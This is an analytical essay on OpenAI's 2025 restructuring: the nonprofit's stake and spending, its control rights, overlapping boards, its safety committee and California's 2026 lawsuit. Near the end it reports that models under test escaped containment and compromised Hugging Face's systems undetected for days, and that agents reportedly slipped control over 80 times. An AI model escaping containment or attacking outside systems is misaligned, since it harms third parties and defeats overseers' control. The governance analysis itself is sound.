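OpenAI's better argument is that the old structure might never have produced a company worth $10 trillion, because investors would not have funded it. This could be true, but the new structure would have to make the company much more valuable for the nonprofit to do as well as before. Suppose the company would have reached $2 trillion under the old structure, with $1 trillion going to capped holders first and the other $1 trillion to the nonprofit. The PBC would need to be worth about $3.85 trillion for the nonprofit's 26 percent stake to match that.

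### Whether anyone paid for the lost control

OpenAI published one figure for the nonprofit's stake and attributed none of it to control. The company could argue that it owed no premium for control, since the nonprofit still appoints the PBC's directors. Yet the nonprofit lost some of its power, and Not For Private Gain describes the change as a "significant downgrade" from managing the business to holding appointment powers and a veto over safety decisions.

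A control premium of 20 to 40 percent on a $500 billion company would be $100 billion to $200 billion. The nonprofit was due only part of that, since it kept some of its control. Even half of the lower figure would account for $50 billion of its $130 billion stake, leaving $80 billion for the residual interest and everything else. Either the nonprofit received little for control, or the negotiators put a low value on the residual interest. Not For Private Gain would accept the deal if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of the old claims, based on the projections OpenAI gave investors, but it considers that unlikely.

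### Money the nonprofit can spend

Wiblin thought the form of payment could matter almost as much as the amount. Owners of shares in a private company often can't sell them for years, and he believed money for AI safety and governance would do the most good before AGI arrived. He suggested that the nonprofit should be able to sell about 10 percent of its holding each year. Chan Loui had been thinking mainly about the total but came to agree. She compared holding unsellable shares to waiting for someone to die so that you can collect a bequest, and hoped for a mix of cash and equity. She recognized, though, that paying cash would be difficult because OpenAI had so little that it had to keep raising money.

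Under the terms OpenAI announced, the nonprofit received shares and a warrant but no cash. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, but gave no schedule.

The nonprofit gave $7.5 million in grants in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 organisations. The 2025 total was about 0.025 percent of the nonprofit's year-end holdings. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, called the first large round "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

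Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that in March 2026 the nonprofit said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year and made its first full-time hires. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to fulfil. The group also questions whether all the spending is properly charitable. The nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, a programme to help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their business funds.

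Despite its new name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is not subject to the US rule that private foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. On $190 billion, the required payout would be $9.5 billion. Some commentators thought the recapitalization had made the Foundation a private foundation, but Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at Chan Loui's centre at UCLA, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it is still a public charity.

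Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit's stake was worth $190 billion after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's holding fell from 26 to about 22.3 percent, though OpenAI has not confirmed the percentage. If the new investors paid a fair price, the nonprofit lost no value, because its smaller share is of a better-funded company. It could lose value under OpenAI's reported proposal that AI companies give the US government 5 percent of their equity. OpenAI has not said whether its contribution would come out of the nonprofit's shares.

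A stock market listing would make the nonprofit's shares easier to sell. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

Until the nonprofit sells its stake, nearly everything it owns depends on OpenAI. Taylor presents this as an advantage because the nonprofit's resources grow with the company's success. The coalition that petitioned California wants the nonprofit to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections. Denmark's Novo Nordisk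 Foundation, which controls a drug company and is often called the world's wealthiest charity, is a successful model of such concentration. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

The dependence could also affect the nonprofit's judgement. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that a warrant tied to a tenfold rise in the share price gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when its safety committee decides whether to release a model. Selling shares would reduce that conflict and raise money for grants, but it would also weaken the nonprofit's control. Other shareholders can remove a PBC director with a two-thirds vote, which becomes easier to win as the nonprofit sells shares.

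## Whether the nonprofit controls the company under the 2025 agreement

When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, Chan Loui welcomed the news but wanted to know what would back up the words. OpenAI had said only that the nonprofit would be a "large" shareholder in the PBC. She suspected that this meant less than half of the shares, in which case control would have to come from something other than the stake. Talking to 80,000 Hours the next day, she and Wiblin described three things they hoped the final terms would include:

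1. The nonprofit can decide how the company develops AI, and can stop or slow the work, however few shares it owns.
2. Most directors have no financial interest in the company, including indirect interests such as a stake in one of its suppliers.
3. The board has its own experts, enough money to do its job, and full information about the company's work.

Chan Loui's biggest question was about information, because of what happened in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors used their legal power to fire Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

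### The October 2025 terms

The California Attorney General set out the terms in a memorandum with the nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice announced most of the same commitments. The nonprofit holds Class N stock, which is separate from its 26 percent stake and gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit's ordinary shares count in that vote and it opposes a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement.

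The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or weaken the rights attached to that stock. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.

On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, which they must weigh on other matters. The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so investors know about it when they buy. It largely answers Wiblin's worry that shareholders might sue the company for neglecting profit, but only on safety and security matters.

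The rule is also hard to enforce because it governs directors' reasons. A director who accepts OpenAI's argument about staying at the frontier could approve a risky release to keep up with a competitor and honestly say that the share price did not influence the decision.

The nonprofit holds its most direct power through its Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the committee, cannot be a PBC director, but he can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The committee's authority comes from a September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board. The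 memorandum requires advance notice to California of any material change to that authority, but not the state's consent.

California must also receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a material reduction in the Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The state can hire experts to review such a plan at the nonprofit's expense, but it would have to go to court to stop one. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under the memorandum, which specifies no penalty for a breach.

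The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, so California would have to enforce it against the nonprofit, which would then have to press the PBC. In May 2025, Wiblin worried that if the lawyers set up this arrangement badly, the nonprofit could tell the state that it no longer had the power to make the company comply. Chan Loui agreed, and thought the attorneys general would have the most influence before the deal closed.

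### What changed from the old structure

| | Structure before October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company | A general partner that the nonprofit controls | The PBC | The PBC, with directors the nonprofit appoints |
| Mission or profit | Mission first in everything | Directors balance the two | Mission only on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
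| Nonprofit's power over releases | Full control, with a safety committee from 2024 | None announced | Its committee can halt them |
| Nonprofit's say over a sale | Its consent and Microsoft's | No veto announced | Its written approval |

As Wiblin explained, the general partner let the nonprofit give the company direct instructions and replace its chief executive. Now, to change a business decision unrelated to safety, the nonprofit has to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them.

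Wiblin suggested that this might not be much of a loss, since owners rarely intervene in particular decisions. Chan Loui thought the nonprofit should ask for the power to intervene, but only in decisions that mattered to its purpose. It could leave ordinary products alone and keep the right to stop or delay dangerous work, regardless of the size of its stake. The committee's powers come close to this. On paper, the agreement largely passes the first test, and it is far stronger than the December plan.

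How much control the nonprofit has depends on what "safety and security" covers. Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026 and found that OpenAI had not published the committee's contract or explained how it interprets the phrase. The group could not tell, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

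Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so if the nonprofit's board replaced the PBC's directors, most of its members would be removing themselves from the PBC's board.

Corporate groups often share directors, and this helps the nonprofit's board learn what the company is doing. But under the old structure, those directors always had to put the nonprofit's purpose first. Nine of the eleven directors now also have duties to a company whose shareholders expect a return. The agreement requires them to take annual training on both sets of duties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

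The agreement required at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. In July, OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. The nonprofit met the requirement on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy review published for the agreement's first anniversary, called this "the bare minimum" and suggested it might be a public relations move.

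A board that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, where he and Kolter should have more influence than they do as two of the full board's eleven members.

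The agreement's treatment of financial interests improves on OpenAI's old definition of independence, which considered only equity. A majority of the PBC's directors must now have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies as independent.

*Not For Private Gain* acknowledges that Altman is the only director who works for the company, but says that most of the others have ties to its business. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI.

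These ties are the kind of indirect interest that Chan Loui wanted the new definition to cover. They don't show that any director put a private interest first, and a board with experience in technology and finance will have some of them. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell how the policy treats such ties.

### How the committee has used its powers

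The best evidence that the nonprofit really controls the company is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that the public knows little about when and why the committee stepped in. The committee predates the recapitalization, so some or all of the delays may have happened under the old structure. The company may not have pushed back because it respects the committee's authority, or because the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

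In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the incident happened during internal testing. The committee's responsibilities also cover "model development", so it may have had the authority to intervene earlier. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about previous containment failures. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation into the incident.

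OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Kolter's right to see what the PBC's directors see would not have helped, because the company itself had missed the problem. A committee with its own technical staff might have questioned the company's monitoring beforehand.

There is no public evidence that the committee has such staff. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit has hired people for grantmaking and general operations but has no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about safety research, which the nonprofit does not do, but in his answer he did not mention the nonprofit's job of overseeing the company.

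The nonprofit has the means to do that job, since it has money and can borrow the PBC's staff. Borrowed staff would be reviewing their own employer, so hiring outside experts would come closer to what Chan Loui wanted. A lawyer at OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, which shows how far the nonprofit relies on the company.

The committee also depends on employees who are willing to report problems. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press'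 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A committee without its own investigators would have trouble determining which account is right.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including the AI evaluator METR, would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could give the committee some of the technical information it lacks.

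### What the attorneys general have done since

In October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta said the concessions the state had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

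Other states also began to investigate OpenAI, but mainly as a consumer business. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that 42 attorneys general were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection.

Bonta announced an investigation after the Hugging Face incident and sued on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a company culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. It names both the nonprofit and the PBC as defendants. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

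OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

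Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which he could also use against a company with no ties to a charity, so the suit doesn't test whether the 2025 agreement can be enforced. The complaint also refers to the nonprofit and the PBC together as "OpenAI", so its general allegations don't distinguish between an oversight failure by the nonprofit and a safety failure by the company. Bonta is seeking penalties from the nonprofit, whose charitable assets he is responsible for protecting.

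The complaint casts doubt on how well the state can monitor OpenAI. Under the memorandum, members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. Yet Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

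The agreement also requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. In September 2026, a month before the first anniversary of the recapitalization, Not For Private Gain found that no report had appeared. The group wants the first report to explain how often the committee has intervened, what resources it has, and whether OpenAI still stands by its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. Chan Loui had called that promise a wonderful commitment but doubted that OpenAI would ever keep it.

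### Control after a stock market listing

OpenAI's planned IPO would bring in public shareholders who never agreed to treat their money as a donation. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell all its equity and still control the PBC's board, because its Class N stock is separate from that equity. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, which has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the risks of this structure to investors.

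Their reading fits the memorandum, which ties the nonprofit's powers to its Class N stock and does not require it to hold a minimum number of other shares. But if the nonprofit had no ordinary shares, it could not vote against a removal, which would then need the support of only two-thirds of the other shareholders instead of about 90 percent.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive a listing, and OpenAI has not done so. Under the current terms, a listing alone would not end the Class N rights. The PBC would need the nonprofit's written approval to weaken them, and California would get 21 days' notice of any material reduction. New investors in the PBC could press for such a change. The nonprofit's board would decide whether to approve it, and nine of its eleven directors would also be directors of the PBC.
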